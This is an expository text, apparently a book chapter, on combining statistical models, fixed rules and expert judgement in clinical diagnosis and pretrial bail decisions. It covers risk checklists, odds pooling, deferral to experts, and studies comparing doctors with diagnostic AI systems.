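To make such a checklist, researchers usually start with a regression model in which each sign multiplies the odds of illness. Suppose a patient with no signs has odds of 1 to 20, fever multiplies the odds by 1.8, and confusion multiplies them by 3. The full model gives a risk of 8% to a patient with fever alone and 13% to one with confusion alone. The researchers then let each point stand for a factor of 2.2 and round each sign to the nearest whole number of points. Fever and confusion are worth one point each, so the checklist gives both patients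 a risk of 10%. A doctor with a treatment threshold of 12% would treat the confused patient under the full model but neither patient under the checklist.

The checklist loses other information too. A 64-year-old patient gets no points for age and a 65-year-old gets one, though their risks are almost the same. The risk that each total represents still changes with the base rate.

In return, a doctor can add up the points at the bedside, and anyone can check the sum. Coarse weights may also transfer better to new places, because precise ones partly reflect chance patterns in the original data. A fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019) cites both easier scoring and wider applicability as reasons for rounding the numbers in the Public Safety Assessment. Easier scoring no longer matters there, since APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand to prevent mistakes. APPR's *High-Fidelity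 Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* also requires courts that build their own software to run 200 test cases first. Rounding still makes the score transparent, because a defendant's lawyer can redo the calculation on paper and find a missed hearing that the court counted twice.

### The rules judges already follow

The two-factor rule that best described most bail decisions in Dhami and Ayton's study is called a fast and frugal rule. A judge using such a rule asks one question at a time in a fixed order and stops at the first answer that settles the case. For example, a judge might refuse bail whenever the prosecutor opposes it, and otherwise ask only whether the defendant has broken bail conditions before.

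Manchanda and colleagues looked for simple rules in 22,361 real bail decisions by 21 Harris County magistrates. They fitted decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no questions) to each magistrate's decisions. Trees that used at most five questions per case matched 75% to 100% of a magistrate's decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Age, previous warrants and certain types of charge generally mattered most.

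These figures overstate the fit. Before calculating them, the researchers excluded every case that none of their good trees got right, which removed between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions. Magistrates also refused to release people without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always refused would have matched that share of decisions. A tree can also match a magistrate's decisions without describing how the magistrate reached them.

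More troubling, the study found that the same magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. A shared rule would remove much of the difference between magistrates, and in routine cases it might replace less individual judgement than critics of fixed rules fear.

The cases that fitted no tree are a reason to keep the magistrates. The researchers read the records for a sample of these cases, and every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. A fixed rule using the same database would have missed all of these.

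### Rules that check a model's output

Suppose a language model drafts a treatment plan for a patient with sepsis. A rule engine (software that applies fixed rules) can extract the drug and dose from the draft and check them against the patient's allergies, kidney function and maximum safe dose. It then passes the order, blocks it or sends it to a pharmacist. A dangerous order can still get through if the engine extracts the wrong dose or nobody has recorded the allergy. Making the model fill in a structured order form instead of writing free text makes extraction errors less likely, but doesn't help with unrecorded allergies.

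Checking each output is more practical than proving that the model is safe. According to *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the work needed for such a proof grows exponentially with the size of the network, so a proof is infeasible for large language models without major simplification.

In *From engineering principles to healthcare practice*, Domingues (2026) put guideline-based rules around prediction models for cancer and intensive care. The rate of contraindicated recommendations, those unsafe for the patient's condition, fell from 18% to 6%. The paper reports a 78% reduction in guideline violations, although a fall from 18% to 6% is a 67% reduction. A rule against unsafe treatments should reduce them almost by definition, so the remaining 6% is more informative than the size of the drop. The test used stored records, so it cannot show whether patients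 would have done better.

*Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (Wielinga and Heyninck, 2025) tested a system that accepts a model's answer if the model's confidence is above 60%, and otherwise applies rules learned from the same data. The tests covered four types of model on five small public datasets. Adding the rules significantly raised accuracy in six of the 20 combinations, significantly lowered it in two and made no significant difference in the rest. One weak model improved from 73% to 94% on autism screening, but the rules alone achieved 93%. The best hybrid never beat the best ordinary model on the same dataset by more than 0.2 percentage points, so choosing a better model would have helped about as much as adding rules.

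Neither set of results comes from a language model. Guo and colleagues list auditing language models as one of the field's open challenges. *Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Models for Ethical AI in Risk-Sensitive Domains* (Kolli, 2025) describes a design in which a neural network reads scans and rules enforce dose limits. The paper's charts use synthetic data, so they are not evidence that the design works.

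### Common failures and their remedies

Cutoffs can make a small difference in risk decisive. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) found that the share of released New Mexico defendants who stayed out of trouble fell from 92% at the lowest new-arrest score to about 60% at the highest. The average drop was about six percentage points per step, and one step was enough to change Dane County's recommendation from a signature to cash bail. Courts can reduce the cutoff's effect by showing judges the facts and scores behind the recommendation, as APPR requires. They can also require closer review of cases just above or below the cutoff.

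Rules written separately may conflict. A sepsis protocol may call for a large volume of fluid when a heart failure protocol restricts it. New Jersey's framework avoids this by applying its rules in order, with the legal limit on detention last so that it overrides any increases from earlier rules. A hospital can also rank its protocols, or send any patient who meets the criteria for both to a senior doctor. Testing the rules on old records before launch would show how often they conflict.

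Rules also go out of date. Severson and colleagues cite a study of Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, in which the tool's age factors had virtually no correlation with the outcomes they were supposed to predict. If the same were true in Dane County, the invented shoplifter would face cash bail at 22 because of an age factor that predicts almost nothing. The remedy is to retest on a schedule. CJA's *Updating the Data* (March 2026) announced new court attendance figures for New York City's release score. Changes in the law are easier to handle if the list of charges is separate from the model. After New Jersey created two burglary offences in October 2024, the Supreme Court of New Jersey issued a revised framework the next month without needing to refit the scores.

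The failures that are hardest to fix involve unusual cases. A 30-year-old with pneumonia and dangerously low oxygen can score 0 on CURB-65 because the score does not include oxygen levels. Liver cancer can put a patient in danger while the blood tests in the MELD score still look good, so American doctors may apply to a review board for a higher place on the transplant waiting list. Such exceptions need limits and records. APPR warns that too many can overshadow the rule, and Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, recommended clearer procedures for overrides and monitoring of their use. If the records show that judges keep overriding a score for the same reason and are usually right, the rule should probably account for that reason.

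### Who may overrule whom

These examples suggest an order of precedence, with the strongest authority at the top.

| Authority | Who may override it |
|---|---|
| Law and absolute safety limits | Nobody handling the case |
| Gate on who may receive a score | Nobody handling the case; the human decides without a score |
| Doctor or judge | A senior doctor or a higher court |
| Recommendation from the table | The doctor or judge, with a recorded reason |
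| Model's score | The doctor or judge, and any rule above it |

In the California Courts (2024) guidance on another pretrial tool, statutes and court rules first determine who is eligible for detention, so the tool's table covers only the conditions of release. Within those limits, the judge may consider the score along with other information.

Rules can make it harder to override a recommendation in one direction than in the other. Alsdorf and Ireland list what American law requires before a judge can detain someone awaiting trial, including a prompt hearing, a defence lawyer, clear and convincing evidence, and written findings. So a judge who overrides a recommendation of release to detain someone should have to do much more than a judge who overrides it to drop a condition.

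A medical safety rule should be absolute only if no fact about the patient could make the forbidden action safe, and few rules meet that standard. For example, many patients with a penicillin allergy on record turn out not to have one when tested, so a doctor who has checked should be able to override a block on prescribing penicillin.

In urgent cases, treatment may need to start before a doctor reviews it. A hospital can use a standing order that lets nurses start antibiotics once a patient's score passes the cutoff and the allergy check is clear. A doctor then reviews the treatment and makes the final decision.

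## Combining a model's estimate with an expert's

A doctor often estimates a patient's risk before seeing the model's estimate. Suppose that 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. For one of these patients, a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 40%, and a well-calibrated doctor who has not seen that figure gives 30%. The average of the two estimates is 35%, but the correct probability may be 72%, depending on how much evidence they share.

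### Multiplying the odds

The first step is to compare each estimate with the base rate. The base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The model's 40% means odds of 0.67, so the evidence behind it has multiplied the odds by 6. The doctor's 30% means odds of 0.43, so the doctor's evidence has multiplied them by about 3.9. If the two sets of evidence are independent, both factors apply, and the combined odds are 0.11 × 6 × 3.9, or about 2.6, which is a probability of 72%.

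Counting patients shows why the answer is higher than either estimate. Suppose the doctor's 30% is based on a physical sign that 54% of ill patients and 14% of healthy ones have. Consider 1,000 patients whose probability of illness is 40% according to the model. Of the 400 who are ill, 216 have the sign, and of the 600 who are healthy, 84 do. So 216 of the 300 patients with the sign, or 72%, are ill.

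Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the general formula, in which o₁ and o₂ are the odds from the two estimates and π is the base rate:

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

The last term corrects for counting the base rate twice, since each estimate already includes it. Without the correction, the answer for this patient would be 22%, which is lower than either estimate. The estimates of 40% and 30% are both evidence for the disease, because they are four and three times the base rate. A doctor can make the same kind of mistake informally by treating them as evidence against the disease because both are below half.

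The model's output and the doctor's estimate count as independent here only if knowing one does not help predict the other among patients who are ill, and the same is true among patients who are healthy. The two may be nearly independent if the model uses only laboratory results and the doctor relies on a bedside examination.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose instead that the model and the doctor both used only the same X-ray. A shadow on the image is one piece of evidence, even if both detect it. The estimates of 40% and 30% then differ only because the two read the image differently, and the combined estimate should stay near those figures. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which Tammet and colleagues show is correct for repeated evidence, gives 35%. If the model has extracted everything useful from the image and the doctor's reading adds nothing, the answer is 40%. A doctor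 who multiplied the odds would get 72%, about twice the right answer.

In most real cases, the doctor and the model share some of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose the model's factor of 6 comes from a shadow on the X-ray, which triples the odds, and a blood test, which doubles them. If the doctor has already taken the shadow into account but has not seen the blood test, the model adds only a factor of 2. The doctor's odds then rise from 0.43 to 0.86, a probability of 46%.

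A simple average of the probabilities is right when each one applies to one of two equally likely alternatives. If a defendant is equally likely to live with family, where the risk of reoffending is 30%, or in a hostel, where it is 40%, the overall risk is 35%. Tammet and colleagues prove that averaging the probabilities, averaging the log-odds and multiplying without the correction always give results on the same side of 50%, so studies that score only yes-or-no accuracy at that threshold can't show which formula suits a task. The results can fall on different sides of the much lower thresholds that doctors often need.

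Experts do seem to count shared evidence twice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without the output of a model that had read the same images. Of the descriptions the researchers tested, the one that best fitted the answers had radiologists treating the model's reading as independent of their own. The radiologists also gave the model's reading too little weight, raising its factor to the power of only 0.26. For the invented patient, the average weights in the study would give an estimate of about 43%, far below 72%, because underweighting the model largely offsets the double counting.

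The two mistakes don't always offset each other. Suppose a radiologist puts a patient's risk at 60% and then learns that the model gives 30%. If the radiologist treats the model as independent, 30% counts as further evidence of disease because it is above the base rate of 10%, and with the same weights the radiologist would move up to about 67%. But if both have read the same image, the model's figure is a lower estimate from the same evidence, and the radiologist's estimate should fall. In 22.5% of the assessments that Agarwal and colleagues classified, treating the model as independent would move the estimate in the wrong direction like this. Radiologists did worse on those cases with the model's output than without it.

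Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out mathematically when this mistake outweighs the benefit of advice. They define overlap as the share of the model's information that the human already has. When overlap is low, seeing the model's output helps even a doctor who ignores the overlap. When it is moderate, a strong model improves that doctor's decisions, but a weak one makes them worse. When it is high, showing the doctor the output is never the best arrangement, because the doctor would decide better alone if the model is weak, and the model would decide better alone if it is strong. A doctor who allowed correctly for the overlap would never be worse off for seeing the output.

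A hospital choosing a model should therefore ask what the model would add to its doctors' knowledge, which accuracy alone does not show. Amin and colleagues point out that when a disease is rare, two sources of evidence can be far more useful together than separately. Suppose 1% of patients are ill and doctors treat a patient when the probability of illness reaches 20%. If a model and a doctor each have independent evidence that multiplies the odds of illness by 10, either alone raises the probability to only about 9%, and the patient goes untreated. Combining their evidence raises it to about 50%, so the patient is treated.

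### Four rules for yes-or-no answers

Often the model only flags a case or doesn't, and the doctor only reports a finding or doesn't, so there are no probabilities to pool. A hospital could then follow the doctor, follow the model, act if either result is positive, or act only if both are.

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) calculated how each rule would have performed on 920 patients at a Turkish emergency department. A commercial model and one emergency physician separately checked each patient's chest X-ray for eight findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib. The reference was a CT scan from the same visit.

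| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the doctor | 62.0% | 92.5% | 87.4% |
| Follow the model | 73.0% | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Act if either reports it | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Act only if both report it | 45.0% | 99.5% | 90.4% |

Following the model gives the fewest total errors, but the best rule depends on the treatment threshold. The study's figures imply that a finding was real about 95% of the time when both the model and the doctor reported it, 69% when only the model did, 33% when only the doctor did and 2% when neither did. If the next step is cheap and safe and the threshold is 10%, the hospital should act when either reports the finding. At a threshold of 50%, it should follow the model. At 80%, perhaps for a dangerous operation, it should act only when both report the finding. Following this doctor is not the best rule at any threshold.

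The model and the doctor looked at the same images, but their mistakes were almost unrelated. The model missed 27% of findings and the doctor missed 38%. Both missed about 10%, which is what we would expect if their misses were independent (0.27 × 0.38). In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, however, the radiologists' judgements were highly correlated with that study's model, so a hospital has to measure the overlap and can't infer it from what each reader sees.

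No rule for combining two readings can recover a finding that both readers missed, and in this study both missed 22.4% of lung nodules and masses. Some of these may have been invisible on an X-ray. The physician worked without the patients' histories, so the comparison probably understates what a doctor on duty could add.

Hospitals can apply these rules less strictly by sending disagreements to someone else. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a clinic where senior readers review any mammogram that only the model flags. Without such a review, radiologists may accept one kind of result more often than the other. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lung and found that radiologists agreed with 97% of the model's negative results but only 84% of its positive ones. They tended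 to report a clot only when they and the model both found one.

### What complementarity requires

An aided human can do better than any of the four rules by choosing case by case whom to believe. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved how good those choices must be. Their main theorem assumes that whenever the human's first answer and the model's answer agree, the final decision is the same. It uses two definitions:

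- Human correction means that when the final decision follows the human against the model, the human is right more than half the time.
- Algorithmic correction means that when the final decision follows the model against the human, the model is right more than half the time.

Under that assumption, complementarity occurs if and only if both conditions hold. The aided human's answers differ from the model's only where the human overruled it. Each justified overruling gains a correct answer and each unjustified one loses one, so the aided human beats the model only if more overrulings are justified than unjustified. Likewise, the final answers differ from the human's first answers only where the human switched to the model's answer, so they improve on the first answers only if switching is right more often than wrong.

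In one of the paper's data sets, radiologists diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans, saw a model's answer and then gave a final one. Their first answers were right 76% of the time and their final answers 77%, still below the model's 80%. In 67 disagreements they switched to the model's answer, and they were right to do so in 46, so algorithmic correction held. In the other 440 they kept their own answer but were right in only 202, so human correction failed.

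Altogether, the radiologists settled 248 of 507 disagreements correctly, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin. Their first answers had been right in only 223 of those cases, so the advice still helped them a little.

The paper applies the same count to six other data sets. Each pair of numbers in the table shows how many disagreements the clinicians settled correctly and how many they settled incorrectly.

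| Task | First answers right | Model right | Final answers right | Kept own answer (rightly / wrongly) | Switched to model (rightly / wrongly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
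| Endoscopy: small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

Clinicians and the model together were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven comparisons: spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. In all three, the clinicians' first answers were more accurate than the model's. In the other four, the model was more accurate, and the clinicians' corrections never improved on its answers.

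Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest instead that clinicians lost more by ignoring good advice than by trusting bad advice. In each of the four failures, clinicians wrongly kept their own answer at least five times as often as they wrongly gave it up. A better model is also right in more of the disagreements, so a clinician who usually keeps their first answer will fail the test of human correction even if the model hasn't discouraged them from correcting it.

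Five of the seven studies used simulated models, with advice constructed by researchers, and one of these five showed complementarity. The spinal and colorectal studies used real models, and both showed complementarity. Perhaps experts can recognise a real model's mistakes from clues that artificial mistakes lack, but two studies are too few to establish that.

The spinal study also violated the theorem's assumption. Where clinicians and the model had agreed, the clinicians abandoned 16 correct answers and corrected 10 wrong ones, a net loss of six. Where they had disagreed, the clinicians' final answers included 36 more correct ones than the model's and 33 more than their own first answers. Both gains were much larger than the loss, and a more general theorem in the paper requires only that both exceed any such loss.

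These theorems restate complementarity in terms of disagreements and can't predict whether a given group of doctors will achieve it. They also treat a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally serious errors. In practice, they can help a hospital work out why its doctors fall short of complementarity. If the doctors fail at human correction, the hospital needs to help them recognise when the model is right. If they fail at algorithmic correction, it needs to make them warier of the model.

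### Why good probabilities are not enough

When a doctor and a model disagree, their overall accuracy doesn't show which to trust in that particular case. Perfectly calibrated probabilities for every case don't solve the problem either. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, such as following the more confident source, will in some possible setting do worse than the less accurate source, unless the rule essentially always follows the same source.

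For example, two hypothetical hospitals each have 100 patients, and the model and the doctor produce the same probabilities at both.

| Model | Doctor | Patients | Ill at Hospital A | Ill at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

At both hospitals, the model and the doctor are perfectly calibrated. Each gives 50 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 40 of them are ill. Each gives the other 50 a 40% chance, and 20 of them are ill. At either hospital, someone who used only the model's or only the doctor's estimates, and called every patient above 50% ill, would classify 70 of the 100 patients correctly.

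If the hospitals follow whichever estimate is further from 50%, so that 80% outweighs 40%, Hospital B diagnoses 80 patients correctly but Hospital A only 60, fewer than it would using either source alone. Averaging the probabilities or multiplying the odds gives the same results. If the hospitals call patients ill only when both estimates are above 50%, Hospital A diagnoses 80 correctly and Hospital B 60.

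A disagreement between the doctor and the model means different things at the two hospitals. At Hospital A, perhaps each responds to misleading signs that the other correctly ignores, so an alarm from only one of them is always false. At Hospital B, perhaps each can detect a form of the disease that the other misses, so an alarm from only one of them is always right. Neither the doctor's record nor the model's, taken alone, shows which kind of hospital they are in.

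The theorem still allows deferring to a calibrated source when it gives exactly 0% or 100%, because it is then always right. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main authority and letting the other overrule only obvious errors. Meehl's broken leg is close to such a case. A confidence of 95% is not enough, because the prediction may be wrong in exactly the cases where it conflicts with the other source.

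This result describes the worst case, so it does not show that pooling usually fails. Odds pooling works as intended when the evidence is independent. When nobody can vouch for independence, the alternative is to collect data on how often the model and the expert are each right when they disagree. A hospital can collect this data if it records the doctor's opinion before showing the doctor the model's estimate, and later learns the diagnosis. A court can collect it only for the defendants it releases.

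### Deferring the uncertain cases

With such data, a hospital can decide in advance who should handle which cases. In deferral, the model decides the cases on which it is more reliable than a human and passes on the rest. The table shows 1,000 invented scans, grouped by the model's probability of disease.

| Model's probability | Scans | Model right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 700 | 686 | 672 |
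| 10% to 60% | 200 | 140 | 160 |
| Above 60% | 100 | 92 | 88 |
| All scans | 1,000 | 918 | 920 |

The model and the radiologist are almost equally accurate overall, but the radiologist is better in the middle group and the model is better at both ends. If only the middle group goes to the radiologist, together they get 686 + 160 + 92 = 938 scans right. The radiologist reads 200 scans instead of 1,000, and patients at the ends don't have to wait for review.

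The cutoffs of 10% and 60% have to come from data. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the model together with a "rejector" that chooses which cases to pass to the expert. This lets the model specialize in cases where the expert is weak. But hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built CoDoC, a system that leaves the model unchanged. For each past case, it needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates how reliable the model and the clinicians are at each score, and defers to the clinicians where they are more reliable.

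Trying every pair of cutoffs and keeping the best is unstable because serious diseases are rare. CoDoC's British breast-screening data had 12,169 cases for setting the cutoffs, of which only 243 were cancers. Many pairs can perform equally well on so few cancers but differently on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates so that a few unusual cases can't move the cutoffs far.

On the records of 25,856 other British women, CoDoC raised specificity to 96.9%, from 96.1% for the usual reading by two people, with no loss of sensitivity. It would have cut the readers' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial models. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that, with the other two, no deferral rule based on the model's score could have significantly improved the results. All these results were calculated from old records, in which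 clinicians read every kind of case and were not working with a model that passed them only some.

Deferral fails if the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for people. If the radiologist in the invented example got only 140 of the middle group right, the total would be 918, the same as for the model alone, and the 200 readings would achieve nothing. With 130 right, the total would be 908, and it would be better to use the model alone.

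The evidence is mixed on whether doctors do better than a model on the cases it finds hard. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found that physicians were much less accurate on the cases that a model got wrong, even when they had not seen its answer. But Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists beat the model on cases where it was uncertain. They calculated the best division of labour for one group of lung findings, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the model should decide almost every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should handle about half the cases, most of them without seeing the model's output, because they combined it so badly with their own judgement.

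Some reports make deferral look better than it is by scoring only the cases the model keeps. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2021), a model that diagnosed heart attacks from hospital discharge summaries improved its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, from 0.74 to at least 0.90 by deferring some patients to doctors. Any model scores better on the remaining cases if it can defer the ones it is likely to get wrong. Patients benefit only if the doctors diagnose the deferred cases more accurately than the model would have.

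Those doctors may also become less accurate as they work through many difficult cases. Most deferral methods assume that the human is equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' sensitivity fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. A system that accounts for this would send doctors fewer cases late in a session. Doctors may also change how they read cases when they know that they see only those the model couldn't settle, and past records can't show how.

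When the model is confident but wrong, the case never reaches a human who might notice what the model missed. In the invented example, the model wrongly decides 22 scans in the top and bottom groups. A hospital can look for these mistakes by sending radiologists a random sample of the confident cases without telling them which scans those are. The sample would also show whether the cutoffs still suit the hospital's patients.

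## Models and experts compared on the same cases

To divide work sensibly between a model and its doctors, a hospital needs measurements of how both perform on the same cases. Researchers have made such comparisons for almost a century, and the earliest that Meehl found concerned parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. Burgess scored each prisoner on 21 facts, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had held a job, and gave one point for each favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

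In his 1928 report, Burgess compared a cutoff of ten points with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men who had come before the board.

| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The points did at least as well as the better psychiatrist in each column. They also gave a forecast for every man, while the psychiatrists could mark hard cases as uncertain. Still, about half the men classed as likely violators by the points did not violate parole.

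Meehl's 1954 book generalized this kind of contest. The expert and the formula get the same facts, choose among a few possible answers, and are judged by how often they are right. Meehl argued that the formula would never do worse under those conditions. Many psychologists thought the exercise misguided. Gordon Allport had written in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of doing so, because his own life determines what he will do. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint about medicine in 1952 by pointing out that if every patient were unique, doctors could learn nothing from their past patients either.

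Later reviews mostly supported Meehl. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues collected 136 comparisons between experts and mechanical rules of any kind. The rule was more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and the expert was clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 comparisons between experts and statistical formulas only. The formula was more accurate in 52%, the two were roughly level in 38%, and the expert was more accurate in 10%. Formulas are therefore rarely less accurate than experts, but they are often only slightly more accurate or no better. Equal accuracy is a good reason to use a formula if it saves an expert's time, but a weak one if the expert has to see the patient anyway.

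### Does the scoring decide the winner?

Recht accepts these results but argues that the rules of the contest nearly guarantee them. Suppose each person has recorded facts x, and anyone with the same facts must get the same prediction, p. The outcome is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not, and S is the score for a prediction once the outcome is known. If a share q of the people with facts x reoffend, their average score is

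q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The best prediction for the group depends only on its reoffending rate, q, and the measure used to score predictions, S. One common choice of S is the Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, for which lower is better. With this score, the best prediction is q itself, which is what a statistical table is used to estimate. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

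If 30 of 100 prisoners with identical records will reoffend, a table that gives each of them a 30% chance has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A psychiatrist who gives half of them 10% and the other half 50%, on a hunch unrelated to what they later do, scores 0.25. But if the hunch is sound, so that 5 of the first half and 25 of the second reoffend, the psychiatrist scores 0.17. An expert can therefore beat the table on average score, but only by giving different predictions to people with the same record. Real experts can do this whenever they notice something that the record leaves out.

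The derivation also describes the table that would have been best in hindsight. A real table uses rates estimated from past cases, which can be badly out of date, so a good expert could beat it. Experts rarely did, and this is a finding about experts that could not have been derived from the algebra.

Recht also objects that the people affected care more about their own case than about the average. Meehl's answer was to count how often clinicians have been right when they said a patient was an exception. A patient who does not know whether they are an exception has good reason to want the method that is right most often for patients like them, unless the doctor has a record of spotting exceptions.

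A score is harder to defend when it treats unequal mistakes as equal. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports a French-led comparison of 652 physicians with three models on 1,117 skin cases, many of them rare or atypical. Dermatologists with over ten years' experience chose correctly among nine diagnoses 74.2% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the best model, PanDerm. PanDerm did much better than the physicians overall at separating benign from malignant cases, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82 against their 0.65.

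But PanDerm's higher balanced accuracy came from rarely calling benign lesions malignant. Its specificity was 94%, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%, and the physicians caught more of the cancers. Suppose a group of doctors had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 40%, which also gives a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Among 100 lesions, 20 of them malignant, they would find four more cancers than the model and raise about 43 more false alarms. If missing a cancer is worse than about 11 needless biopsies, the doctors' decisions are better despite their much lower balanced accuracy.

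### Diagnosing from cases, records and skin images

Language models now answer open-ended questions, such as what is wrong with a patient, which Meehl thought would still need a clinician. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors who decide what to ask and which tests to order. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), it solved 83% of complex cases, while general physicians solved 36%.

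*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a game based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The player, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and then asks questions or orders tests. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the real patient never had, this model makes up a plausible result. Another model grades the final diagnosis.

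In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, investigated a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of tests and visits. With the panel, the system asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

The design put the doctors at a disadvantage. All 21 in the earlier version were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and they could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues. They solved only 20% of their cases. The cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. That is a serious gap for a hospital, because most people with a headache do not have a rare illness. EconoTimes'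 *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports a score of 80% on a separate set of emergency cases, though Begeek notes that the panel improved results less there. Microsoft plans to compare the system with doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Accuracy can also be expensive. In the earlier version, o3 alone solved 79% of cases at a cost of $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. The panel reached 80% accuracy at about $2,400 per case. The cost of using ordinary language models may be closer to that of o3 alone. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those the physicians chose.

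A second study in *Science*, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), used the written records of 76 real emergency patients, randomly selected at Beth Israel Deaconess. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each read the records and listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them, and they could almost never tell whether a list came from the model or a physician. The table shows how often the lists from o1 and from each of the first two physicians included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

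| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Seen by the emergency doctor | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The model's lead was widest at triage, where the records hold the least information. But the study had only 76 patients, and the gap between o1 and the better physician at triage was nine patients. The model is from 2024, so newer models would probably do better on the same records.

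The emergency records provide better evidence about messy data than the Microsoft study does, because nobody had edited them to pick out the relevant facts. Clinicians do this when they write case reports, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that such cases may overstate a model's ability. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the model's success with messy data was his main conclusion. But the records were still text that doctors and nurses had written after seeing the patient. Neither the model nor the two physicians could see how ill the patient looked or hear how they were breathing.

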